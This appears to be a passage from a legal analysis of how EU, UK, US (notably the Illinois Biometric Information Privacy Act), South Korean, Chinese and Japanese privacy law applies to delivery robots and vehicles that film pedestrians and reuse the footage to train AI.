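The pushchair project would probably pass if the company saved only the encounters and blurred them on the robot. The company would have to blur the clips carefully, because children would appear in many of them and the GDPR gives children's interests particular weight. Keeping all of the fleet's video to pretrain a general navigation model would be harder to justify, because most of the people in it would have nothing to do with any known problem. Licensing the footage to other developers would be the hardest to justify,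 because the safety benefit might arise in another city or not at all, and the company would give up direct control over what happens to the images.

Anyone in the footage may also object for reasons specific to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. A woman hiding from a violent former partner would have a strong objection to a clip that shows her street and the time she leaves for work.

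### Reusing operational footage for training

Many companies decide to train on recordings they already have. Under the GDPR, this is a change of purpose, and the company has to check whether training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. It has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context of the recording and its relationship with the people recorded. It also has to consider how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect those people, and which safeguards it can add.

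The clip of a robot hitting a glass bus shelter is a fairly easy case, because training a glass detector on it is one way to fix the fault the company was investigating. That training doesn't require the person waiting inside the shelter, so the company can cut them out of the clip. Coco's plan to pretrain on its stored street video would be much harder to defend under European law, because its 2022 policy did not list training as a purpose of the video and the new use covers everyone the robots ever passed.

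A company can avoid the compatibility test by naming training as a purpose from the outset. It then needs a legal basis for training from the first day of recording, and cannot treat the footage as a by-product of navigation. CMS recommends that every batch of field data pass an internal approval step before it reaches the training team. This seems sensible, because otherwise an engineer could in effect make the legal decision by copying a folder.

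### Detecting a person and identifying one

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life, and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. A company that relies on legitimate interests to process such data also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent.

Under the Board's guidelines, video of a face falls into the biometric category only when software processes it in a specific way to identify the person. A robot that compares faces with a list of registered customers would therefore be covered, while one that brakes when it detects a human shape would probably not. CMS draws the same distinction but advises checking each case.

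Whether tracking software identifies a pedestrian depends on what it stores. To predict where he will walk, a robot might label him "person 14" for six seconds and then delete the record. If the software stores a description of his body and gait that lets it recognise him the next morning, it has started to identify him, even without his name.

Footage can also reveal sensitive facts without any biometrics. The Board says that video of a person in a wheelchair is not special-category data in itself, but becomes special-category data if the company processes it to deduce something about their health. In 2022, the EU Court took a broad view of indirect clues in a case about Lithuanian officials who had to name their partners in published declarations. It held that the names could reveal sexual orientation and therefore needed the extra protection.

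This creates a problem for well-meaning developers, who may want to label every wheelchair in the training images to teach a robot to leave wheelchair users more room. Each label also marks a person as probably disabled. A cautious developer would label the wheelchair as an object, remove the user's face and record nothing else about them. This approach helps much less when a robot films worshippers going into a mosque, or patients in a cancer ward, because the place itself reveals the sensitive fact. Under the Board's guidelines, the company cannot argue that people made the information public by walking into view.

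### Assessing risks and informing people

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it systematically monitors a publicly accessible area on a large scale. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out how the controller will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. CMS regards the assessment as the norm for mobile robots in shared spaces and recommends writing it alongside the safety assessment, while engineers can still change the design. A company can break the law by omitting the assessment even when a proper one would probably have supported its plan, as Volkswagen did with drives that the regulator then found acceptable.

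People also have a right to know that they are being recorded, and in December 2025 the EU Court clarified when they must be told. The case concerned ticket inspectors in Stockholm whose body cameras recorded images and sound throughout each shift (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026). The cameras overwrote the recording after one minute unless an inspector saved it, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026). The Swedish regulator fined the transport company, partly for telling passengers too little.

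The company replied that it had collected the data indirectly. The GDPR's rules on informing people depend on how the data was collected. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person concerned must inform them at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from other sources. It generally gives the controller up to a month to inform people and makes an exception if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

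The Court of Justice of the EU decided that Article 13 of the GDPR applies. According to its press release *GDPR* (2025), a controller that observes somebody collects data directly from them, even if they do nothing and do not know about it. The controller can put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. The Court left the fine to the Swedish courts.

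The inspectors' cameras worked much like a robot's ring buffer, so the reasoning very probably covers delivery robots. An operator must give passers-by the essential information when the robot films them, which makes the design of signs and signals on the robot a legal matter. The operator cannot wait until it has saved a clip, or argue that informing everybody on the street would take too much effort. A developer that later buys the footage gets it from another source, so Article 14 applies if the footage is still personal data for the developer.

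### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The GDPR changes are in a separate proposal and, as of early December 2026, are not law.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would no longer count as personal for a company that lacks reasonable means to identify the person, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains. It also proposed a new article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The member states resisted, and in April they still opposed the article on training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

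Six months later they changed their position. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data but to accept an article on AI. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. The institutions cannot negotiate a final text until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

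According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's version would allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, but they would still have to weigh these against the interests of the people concerned. Training data could include health data and other special categories only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This exception might help a company whose pavement robot happens to film somebody on crutches, but it would be much less useful to one that sends robots into hospitals knowing they will film patients.

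The campaign group noyb, by contrast, argues in *AI* (2026) that under the same article the law would automatically assume that a company's interest in AI overrides people's rights. KIberblick's reading fits the text better, because the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes weighing the interests. But noyb has a point about the safeguards. The Council's text mentions the right to object, but this would give bystanders nothing new, because they already have that right whenever a company relies on legitimate interests.

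The Council also wants a rule on pseudonymised data that largely follows *EDPS v SRB*. Such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but would become personal again if the recipient passed them to somebody who can. The GDPR would always apply to processors. For a developer that licenses blurred street video, the rule would write the Court's existing position into legislation, and each resale would require a new check of whether the buyer can identify anyone. Any of this could change in the negotiations, so a company that is currently planning a fleet has to design it for the existing rules.

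### Where British law differs

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version. The same legal questions apply to a pavement robot in London, and its operator will usually need to rely on legitimate interests and carry out an impact assessment too.

The largest difference comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which introduced a list of "recognised" legitimate interests for which a company does not have to weigh its interests against other people's. The list includes preventing and investigating crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. An operator might rely on it to keep a clip of somebody smashing a robot, as long as keeping the clip is necessary to prevent or investigate crime. Training a commercial navigation model is not on the list, so the operator still has to weigh its interests in training against those of the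 people it records.

The Act also makes clear that scientific research can be commercial and privately funded. British law treats the reuse of data for research as compatible with the purpose for which it was originally collected, if the researchers apply the required safeguards. A robot company could try to present training as research. This argument is plausible for a study of how pedestrians react to robots, but less so for routine updates to a product.

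British courts may take recent judgments of the EU Court into account, but they do not have to follow them. The rulings on pseudonymised data and body cameras both date from 2025, so an operator in London could still argue that it collects footage of pedestrians indirectly. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the British version of Article 13 has essentially the same wording that the EU judges interpreted.

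## What United States law allows for images and faces

A company can generally film pedestrians in Chicago without first establishing a legal basis, as it would have to in Paris. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, only laws for particular fields, such as HIPAA for health care. Anyone may usually film what they can see from a place where they are allowed to be, and the First Amendment protects much of this filming. *Katz* and the decisions that followed it limit the police, not private firms. A robot company therefore has to check which specific laws its recording might break. The laws that are most expensive to break concern what software extracts from a picture.

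### What the Illinois Act covers

The greatest financial risk comes from Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). Lawmakers passed it when companies were testing finger scans in grocery shops, petrol stations and school cafeterias. They reasoned that people can change a social security number after a leak, but not a fingerprint.

The Act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, and it does not list gait. Ordinary video of a pedestrian is therefore very probably outside the Act, but measurements that software takes from a picture may still be covered. Courts have let people sue over face templates that companies computed from ordinary photographs, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle the best-known case.

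Whether a robot scans face geometry depends largely on what its software computes. A detector that draws a box around a head locates the face without measuring it, but a model that locates the eyes and nose to estimate where a pedestrian is looking comes closer to such a scan.

A LiDAR scanner records a face in more detail at close range. With a beam every 0.2 degrees, it would place about nine points across a face five metres away, but more than eighty across the face of a customer half a metre away. The closer scan might be dense enough to measure a face, although that does not prove that any software does so.

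Before a private company collects an identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It may disclose the data with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant. But it may not sell, lease or otherwise profit from the data, even with the person's consent, so a signed form would not make it lawful to license footage that comes with face scans.

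The Act exempts government agencies, and contractors while they are working for those agencies. A company that inspects pavements for a city could use this exemption, but one that only has a city permit to deliver lunch could not.

The Act also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting. This would probably cover a patient whom a hospital robot scans, but not necessarily the patient's visiting daughter. Companies should not read the exclusion too broadly. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* describes a 2026 decision by the federal appeals court for Illinois. The court revived a suit against Gunnar Optiks, a glasses company, because the judges could not tell from the complaint whether the exclusion applied.

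### How the 2024 amendment changed the damages

If a company violates a person's rights, that person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if it is higher, plus legal fees. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a person can sue without having lost anything, in a case about a boy whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass.

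In 2023 the same court held that every scan counted as a separate violation. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, had required employees to scan their fingerprints at work, and it estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature responded by limiting each person to at most one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

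Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive application of BIPA's 2024 amendment* reports that the April 2026 ruling in *Clay v. Union Pacific* extends the limit to cases that were pending when it took effect. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively* notes that Illinois's own appellate courts had not yet addressed the point. The question does not affect lawsuits over robot deliveries made in 2025 or later, because the new limit was already law.

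### People who never used the product

Clayton Zellmer never had a Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software detected each face, cropped and straightened it, and turned it into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had switched on face recognition, then immediately deleted the signature. Zellmer sued because nobody had asked for his consent.

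A federal district court ruled against Zellmer. The judge thought it absurd to require consent from "every stranger whose face happened to be caught on camera". The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). The Act protects "a person's or a customer's" identifiers, so it covers strangers as well as customers, even if that is inconvenient for the company.

Zellmer still lost, because the appeals court held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone. Meta's product manager had testified that nobody could reconstruct a face from a signature and that the company could not use one to identify non-users. Zellmer replied that the signatures could predict age and gender, but the judges found that this did not identify anyone. The software had also matched him to a woman. The court did not decide whether making a signature and deleting it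 a fraction of a second later counts as collecting it.

This ruling helps a robot company whose tracker discards its numerical description of each pedestrian after a few seconds. It would help much less if the company stored those descriptions and could match them the next day, because the company would then be building a collection to compare people against. Facebook had no template of Zellmer to compare his signature with.

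The Ninth Circuit sits in California, and its reading of an Illinois statute does not bind Illinois courts. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, law professor Eric Goldman (2024) expected litigation under the Act to slow a lot if other courts followed the decision, and saw a possible conflict between appeals courts if they did not. A company cannot win just by promising not to identify anyone. Troutman, a law firm, reports that a federal judge in Illinois let a suit against the trucking company Maverick Transportation proceed even though the plaintiff had not claimed that anyone used the data for identification. The two decisions are compatible if the test is whether a scan could identify a person, rather than whether the company uses it to do so.

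### Who controls the scan

Other cases concern devices that scan faces without sending the results to the manufacturer. Samsung's phones group photographs of the same person by face geometry. In 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over this feature, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). The court held that BIPA requires a company to have some control over the data, and that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Samsung could access, change or use the face templates stored on their phones.

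A federal judge had dismissed a Hyundai customer's claim about a driver-monitoring camera on similar grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Hyundai Defeats Privacy Suit Over Driver Alertness System Data* (2025) reports that the customer had not alleged that Hyundai could access the data. She appealed, and in February 2026 the appeals judges asked her lawyer hard questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai Biometric Privacy Case Meets Skeptical Seventh Circuit* (2026).

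Delivery companies can make little use of these decisions, because they usually operate the robots themselves. The company still holds a face scan stored on its robot, even if the scan never reaches a server. But people who sue a robot company will need facts about its software, because a broadly worded privacy notice will not be enough. In the Samsung case, the company's privacy policy said it "may collect" biometrics, and the judges found this too vague to suggest that the photo app did so.

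### Why the Act fits a passing bystander badly

The Act suits workplaces where a cashier scans a finger at a time clock, because the employer knows the cashier's name and can wait for them to sign a form. A company whose robot passes a pedestrian can't do this, so it has no practical way to comply if the robot's software scans the pedestrian's face in a way that could identify them. The Act doesn't protect the pedestrian if the robot only stores video, even if the clip shows them leaving a clinic and the company keeps it for ten years.

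The Act's list of identifiers does not include scans of gait or body shape, even if they could identify someone. The three-year period in its retention rule runs from the last "interaction", which is hard to apply to somebody who walked past without noticing the robot.

Bystanders would also struggle to bring a case. They have no order record with a date and an address, as a customer does, and may not know which company's robot passed them. They also cannot see whether its software measured their faces. As with opt-outs, identifying the bystanders might require running face recognition on the footage.

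### The suits against Coco and Serve

This helps explain why the first test involves customers. Mitchell Breidinger received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot on 29 September 2025, and Barry Schain received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots, most recently on 4 October. Oberoi reported that they filed separate proposed class actions on 9 October 2026 in Cook County, which includes Chicago.

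Both men say nobody told them that the robots collected biometric data. They allege that cameras and LiDAR measure customers' faces and hands in three dimensions as the customers unlock the compartment and lift out the food. The companies allegedly keep this data to train AI and share it with third parties. According to the complaints, Coco shares data with OpenAI, and Serve licenses video and LiDAR data to other developers. The plaintiffs also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people on the pavement.

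Both companies deny the claims. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, said, "We have not collected biometric data in Chicago", and concluded that the company could not have shared any. If that is true, it defeats the claim against Coco. Serve's denial is narrower. Its spokesperson said that the company does not use its data to identify individuals and that its systems "are not designed" to do so or to create biometric profiles, but the law may cover a scan that could identify someone even if the company never uses it that way.

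Serve licenses such recordings, so the dispute over sharing them is mainly about whether they contain anything the Act covers. The table lists what the customers must prove and how the companies could respond.

| Issue | What the customers must show | What the companies can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Software measured their faces or hands | The robots made only ordinary video and point clouds |
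| Identification | The measurements could identify a person | They were too coarse, or vanished too quickly |
| Control | The company could access or use the data | Little, if it operates the robots itself |
| Consent | They received no written notice and signed no release | A release in the ordering app, if there was one |
| Sharing | Recipients got face or hand scans | Recipients got only street recordings |
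| Fault | Negligence, or intent or recklessness for the higher sum | The company took reasonable care to comply |

The companies do not have the burden of proof, but they could shorten the case with the kind of evidence Meta produced, a sworn account of what the software computes and when it deletes the result. They might also try to move customers' claims to private arbitration if the delivery apps' terms allow it, but this would not work against bystanders, who never accepted any terms.

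Heather (2026), in *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers' Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*, likewise reported only allegations and denials. No ruling or later filing was known as of early December 2026. The companies may try to move the cases to federal court, where the Samsung decision would be binding.

### What the claims could cost

If a class had 10,000 customers and a court found one violation for each, the statutory damages would be $10 million for negligent violations and $50 million for intentional or reckless ones. The lower sum is about a third of the price Serve paid for Diligent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has established the size of either class or that any violation occurred.

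Under the 2024 amendment, Schain's three deliveries would probably count as one violation if the robots had scanned him the same way each time. But the amendment limits recovery only when both the identifier and the method are the same. Lawyers could argue that a face and a hand are two identifiers, or that a camera and a LiDAR scanner are two methods. With two violations per customer, the range in the example would be $20 million to $100 million. A judge could also award less, because under the Act a successful plaintiff "may" recover these sums, and the Illinois Supreme Court has described the damages as discretionary.

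### Biometric laws in Texas and New York City

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Even so, Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion in a settlement. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a plaintiff's filing in another case against Meta, calls it the largest privacy settlement any state had obtained at the time.

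From January 2026, the Texas biometric statute no longer applies to identifiers that a company uses to develop or train an AI system, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A pavement navigation model would normally qualify for this exception. The same training data could therefore be lawful in Texas but expose the company to damages in Illinois.

New York City's biometric law mainly requires notice. Shops and other commercial establishments that collect biometric information from customers must post a conspicuous sign at their entrances, as Nixon Peabody's *New York City biometric law* (2023) explains. This rule does not fit a robot recording on a pavement, where there is no entrance for a sign and passers-by are not the robot's customers. The law has been hard to use even inside shops. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy lawsuit against Amazon, Starbucks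 mostly thrown out* reports that a federal judge dismissed most of a case over palm scanners.

### State consumer privacy laws

About twenty states have general consumer privacy laws, which apply to companies above a certain size or volume of data. California's applies most broadly to robot footage. It covers information that a company could reasonably link to a person, and its definition of biometric information includes gait patterns and images of a face from which software could extract a template. Californians can ask a company to delete their data or stop selling it. Licensing identifiable street video could count as a sale, because the law defines a sale to include an exchange for anything of value.

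These laws exempt publicly available information, but that does not include everything that happens in public. In California, the exemption covers government records and information that a company reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media have lawfully made available to the general public. This fits a public social media post much better than a person's appearance while running an errand, though a company could argue that people make their appearance available by walking down the street. California also excludes from the exemption any biometric information that a company collects without the person's knowledge. Serve's exclusion of "information collected in public spaces" from its privacy rights is broader than California's wording.

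These rights protect bystanders less in practice than they appear to. Under California law, a company need not link anonymous footage to a name just to answer a request. Bystanders can generally sue only over certain data breaches, so enforcement otherwise depends on state officials. Virginia's definition of biometric data excludes video and any data generated from it, so most of what a robot collects falls outside that category.

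### Intrusion and voyeurism

In most states people can sue someone who intentionally intrudes on their seclusion or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Ordinary filming on a street almost never meets this test. The Borings, a Pennsylvania couple, sued Google in 2008 after a Street View car drove up their private road and photographed their house. A federal appeals court rejected their privacy claim because no reasonable person would be highly offended, but it let them sue for trespass, and they eventually accepted one dollar for that claim.

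An intrusion claim is stronger when the setting is more private. In *Shulman v. Group W* (1998), a television crew filmed a woman being rescued from a wrecked car beside a California motorway and then flown to hospital by helicopter. The California Supreme Court held that she could not expect cameras to stay away from the accident scene, but that a jury might find filming her inside the helicopter highly offensive. A hospital robot filming a patient through an open door is closer to the crew filming in the helicopter than at the roadside. In some states, repeatedly pursuing one person can also amount to intrusion, even in public.

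Voyeurism is a crime that can happen on a busy pavement. A 2004 federal law prohibits deliberately capturing images of a person's private areas without consent where they could expect those areas to stay hidden, but it applies only on federal property and in similar places. State laws cover most other places. In 2014 Massachusetts's highest court ruled that the state's law did not cover a man who had tried to photograph up women's skirts on a tram, and legislators changed the law within days.

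Delivery robots have cameras well below eye level, so they may record such images by accident. These crimes generally require intent, which an automatic camera lacks. An employee who searches the archive for such clips and saves them could face much more serious trouble. Engineers should therefore angle low cameras to avoid capturing these images, and the company should restrict who can browse the footage.

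### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2023 the commission alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had let staff and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Under the settlement, Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete models and other products derived from videos it had improperly reviewed.

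For a company that trains on footage, losing a model could hurt more than a fine. The Commission can also hold the company to its public promises, so a company that claims to collect only what navigation requires takes a risk if it uses the same footage for other training. The Commission would still find it harder to make a case over bystanders than over Ring's customers. Ring filmed inside people's homes, and its customers had bought cameras relying on its promises. A pedestrian has bought nothing, and the Commission would have to show that a few seconds of street video caused substantial injury.

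### City permits

Cities can set conditions on recording through permits, without relying on a privacy statute. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance on delivery robots limited each company to three machines and the whole city to nine, allowed them only for testing, and required a human operator within 30 feet. Those limits were mostly meant to keep pavements safe and clear. A city could use the same kind of permit to ban face recognition, cap how long the company keeps video, or require the city's approval before anyone licenses the footage. If the company broke the terms, the city could suspend its permit without proving that a particular pedestrian was harmed.

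Permits can also spread data further by requiring companies to share it with the city. Los Angeles made scooter companies hand over location data from every trip, and in 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a rider's privacy challenge. A city that wants to know where robots block wheelchair ramps should ask for the locations of the blockages rather than the video.

Some states restrict what cities may demand of delivery robots, and California leaves the licensing of driverless cars to state agencies. In October 2026, Illinois lawmakers were considering legislation on autonomous vehicles. In the opinion piece *Will Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?*, Steinke (2026) objected that the legislation's proposed protections for manufacturers raised questions about privacy and public consent. A company planning a fleet therefore has to check state rules before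 negotiating with a city, and a city that wants privacy conditions should write them into the first permit, while the company still needs its approval.

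## Rules for robot and vehicle footage in South Korea, China, Japan and Australia

Since September 2023, South Korea has had a rule written for cameras that move through public places, Article 25-2 of its *Personal Information Protection Act*. The Act's definition, in KLRI's official English translation, covers cameras that people wear or carry and cameras mounted on moving objects, so delivery robots, driverless cars and smart glasses follow the same rule. China has special rules for cars, while Japan and Australia apply their general privacy laws to robots.

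### Filming in South Korea unless someone objects

Article 25-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act bans filming identifiable people in public places for work, with some exceptions, according to Prighter's *Restriction on Operation of Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*. A company may film if it has one of the Act's general legal bases, such as consent. It may also film people who have not refused if it clearly signals the recording, is unlikely to infringe their rights unduly and stays within reasonable limits. It can signal with a light, a sound or a sign. Filming inside toilets, changing rooms and similar places is forbidden except in emergencies.

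The company can therefore lawfully film a pedestrian who notices the sign on its robot and keeps walking. This solves a problem for operators, who previously had to get consent from large numbers of strangers or establish a legitimate interest, according to the law firm guide Chambers. But the guide also doubts whether people who don't want to be filmed will be able to express their refusal adequately. A delivery robot usually has no staff beside it, and by the time someone has read the sign, the camera has already filmed them. If the robot signals only with a light, a blind pedestrian may not know it is filming.

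In 2024 the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, issued a guide to applying the article. A self-driving car must show on its front and both sides that it is filming and who is responsible, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*. Under the guide's separate rules for training AI, companies must normally pseudonymise footage of strangers in public first, for example by pixelating faces, and may use the original only when their research requires it.

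### Special permission to use unblurred video

Companies that wanted to use the original video had to apply to the regulatory sandbox, which exempts approved projects from particular rules for a limited time and under conditions. In November 2023 the government announced that it would open the sandbox to original video for self-driving cars and mobile robots, according to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim (2023). The exemptions last two to four years.

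The conditions replace some of the protections that the exemption removes. For a trial of self-driving buses, the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport (2023) required signs that pedestrians could easily understand, showing when and where the buses ran, what they filmed and why, and how the operator processed the images. The operator also had to minimize the time and scope of filming. Permissions to use original footage have typically required companies to keep the files in a workspace cut off from outside networks and prohibited them from identifying people or passing the video on.

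The main argument for the exemptions is that blurring makes models less accurate. The reasoning, as Bang (2026) reports in *Easier Use of Data for AI* for ZDNet Korea, is that a self-driving system has to learn people's posture and behaviour, where they are in relation to objects, and the small movements of drivers and pedestrians. Uber makes much the same argument for leaving faces unblurred. However, pixelating a face leaves posture and position visible.

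Companies also save money by using original footage. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Unveils Measures to Strengthen Autonomous Vehicle Industry*, the head of SWM, which runs night-time robotaxis in Seoul, welcomed the change because his company could spend time on AI training that it had spent on pseudonymising. That is an understandable business reason, but it would justify using original footage even if blurring did not reduce accuracy.

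The account given by South Korea's transport ministry also suggests that blurring is only a small part of the problem. In its *Plan for a Self-Driving Test City*, published in January 2026, the ministry listed the duty to de-identify faces as one of eight regulatory obstacles. The ministry blamed the country's weak position in self-driving technology on a shortage of capital, trials limited to certain routes and hours, poorly shared data and fear of accidents. The plan gives no figure for how much blurring reduces accuracy. Its main remedy is to put 200 cars on the streets of Gwangju, a city of more than 1.3 million people, and collect far more data.

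### From temporary exemptions to permanent law

Carmakers got the first permanent exemption. In February 2026 the National Assembly amended the law on autonomous vehicles, with effect from 18 June. Companies that operate vehicles on temporary driving permits may now use the video those vehicles record for research and development without anonymising or pseudonymising it, according to SMM's *South Korea Passes Revised Autonomous Vehicle Act* (2026). GCA Korea's *Korea Updates Video Information Management Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that companies must secure the footage and destroy identifiable video five years after collecting it, or face fines or criminal penalties.

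Five years is a long time to keep footage of a stranger's face, but it is at least a fixed limit. None of the four American fleets compared earlier has set one for its street video.

Robot makers complained that the new law left them out. One engineer told the newspaper Segye Ilbo that care and guide robots need to learn from eyebrows, the corners of the mouth and voices, but developers had only pixelated video and altered speech (Lee, 2026, *Outdated Rules Block AI and Robot Innovation*). A sandbox committee had already allowed some delivery robots to train on unaltered footage in May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage*. Robot makers without such an approval still had to blur their footage.

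On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed a broader amendment, to the Personal Information Protection Act itself. It takes effect on 9 March 2027 (Jang, 2026, *AI Privacy Exception Takes Effect Next March*). From then on, a company in any industry can ask the Commission for permission to develop AI with personal data that it collected lawfully for another purpose.

BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), an analysis by another Seoul law firm, explains that the company must meet three requirements:

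- Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the AI difficult to develop.
- The company processes the data in a secure environment or with equivalent safeguards.
- The project serves the public interest, protects people's interests or benefits society, and carries a manifestly low risk of unjustifiably harming anyone's interests.

PIPC's unofficial English press release, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), presents difficulty and public interest as alternatives, but according to BKL's article-by-article account, both are required, along with a manifestly low risk. Almost any robot company can claim to benefit society, since robots with better navigation models bump into fewer people. The low-risk requirement is therefore likely to be harder to meet than the public-interest one, especially for a hospital robot.

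The Commission has 30 days to decide on a new kind of project and 15 days if it has already approved a similar one, according to Bang. It decides which of the Act's protections to suspend for each project. According to BKL, these can include the limits on using sensitive information, the duty to tell people where their data came from, and Article 25-2. The company must disclose the use in its privacy policy, and the Commission must publish the applicant's name and a summary of any risk assessment. The Commission must stop the processing if the company breaks a condition or, without good reason, fails to start within six months.

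A draft decree of 23 November 2026 would add detail by requiring companies to name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it, as Park (2026) reported in *Naming a Responsible Person When Using Personal Data for AI*. The draft would also require a prior risk assessment and strict access control for riskier projects, according to Park's follow-up report the next day.

The permission covers only a new use by the company that already holds the data. BKL advises separate legal analysis for collecting new data and for giving data to third parties. A company with approval to use original footage to improve its own robots could not assume it may also license that footage to other developers.

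The best criticism comes from Kwon Eun-gu, a patent attorney, who pointed out that the pedestrians filmed by delivery robots take the risk but never applied to join a sandbox (Kwon, *AI Must Innovate While Verifying Safety*, 2026). On the day the committee approved the robots, it also approved a system that films unconscious patients in a trauma unit. Its developers have to ask the patients for consent afterwards and de-identify the video, but a delivery company cannot go back to passers-by to ask for theirs. Kwon wants trials to test the limits on data collection, access and retention as thoroughly as they test the technology.

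South Korea lets developers use faces if they can explain why they need them, and requires the Commission to check the explanation. This approach depends heavily on the Commission's judgment, which is the central point of *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, Min's analysis for a privacy association. If the Commission approves nearly every application, or too readily treats new projects as similar to old ones, pedestrians will lose the protection of blurring and get only a notice on a website in return.

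### China's rule that faces stay in the car

China's Several Provisions on Automotive Data Security Management, in force since October 2021, urge companies to process data inside the car unless they really need to send them out. If a company has to record people outside the car for driving safety and cannot get their consent, it must anonymise the footage before providing it to anyone outside the vehicle. It can do this by deleting the images in which people are identifiable or by reducing their faces to outlines.

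In China, a car can use a pedestrian's face to predict whether she will step into the road, but the company may not upload the unblurred clip to train its next model without her consent. Blurring removes facial detail that South Korea has decided to let developers use.

Inspectors can check whether a car complies with this rule by examining what it transmits. In April 2024 the Chinese car industry association and a national cybersecurity body announced that 76 models from six manufacturers, including Tesla, had passed checks that covered whether they anonymised faces outside the car. But outlining faces may not be enough under China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which treats information as anonymised only if it cannot identify a person and nobody can restore it.

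The rules also serve national security. They class video of a car's surroundings that contains faces or number plates as "important data", along with information about military areas. Companies must store such data in China and pass a security assessment before sending them abroad. These requirements apply regardless of pedestrians' preferences and are a serious obstacle for foreign manufacturers that want to pool street video from several countries.

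Developers have less freedom to use footage that China's car rules don't cover. The Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of Europe's "legitimate interests" ground, so a company that cannot rely on consent needs one of a few narrower grounds. Article 26 allows cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and only with prominent signs. Operators may not use the images for any other purpose without the separate consent of each person filmed. A strict reading would rule out training a delivery robot on the images without that consent.

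It is unclear whether a camera on a moving robot counts as "installed" in a public place under Article 26, which fits a camera on a lamp post better. A robot company could argue that the article does not apply, but it would still need a legal basis for handling identifiable footage. Anonymising the footage early is safer, and the company could use the car rules as a model even if a small pavement robot does not count as a car.

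China's 2025 measures on face recognition do not apply to processing faces for research or for training face recognition algorithms, though the general privacy law still does. In voluntary guidelines published in 2024, industry bodies in Shanghai asked makers of humanoid robots to protect human safety and dignity. The guidelines are too general to help an engineer decide what to do with a clip of a passer-by.

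### Japan's exemption for AI development

Japan's parliament passed amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated them a week later as Act No. 56, according to A&O Shearman. The APPI also binds foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan while offering them goods or services. A new exemption allows businesses to collect and provide personal data without consent solely for statistical analysis and AI development, as Jiji Press's *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reported. The exemption is not yet in force, and the main changes are due to take effect by July 2028, within two years of promulgation.

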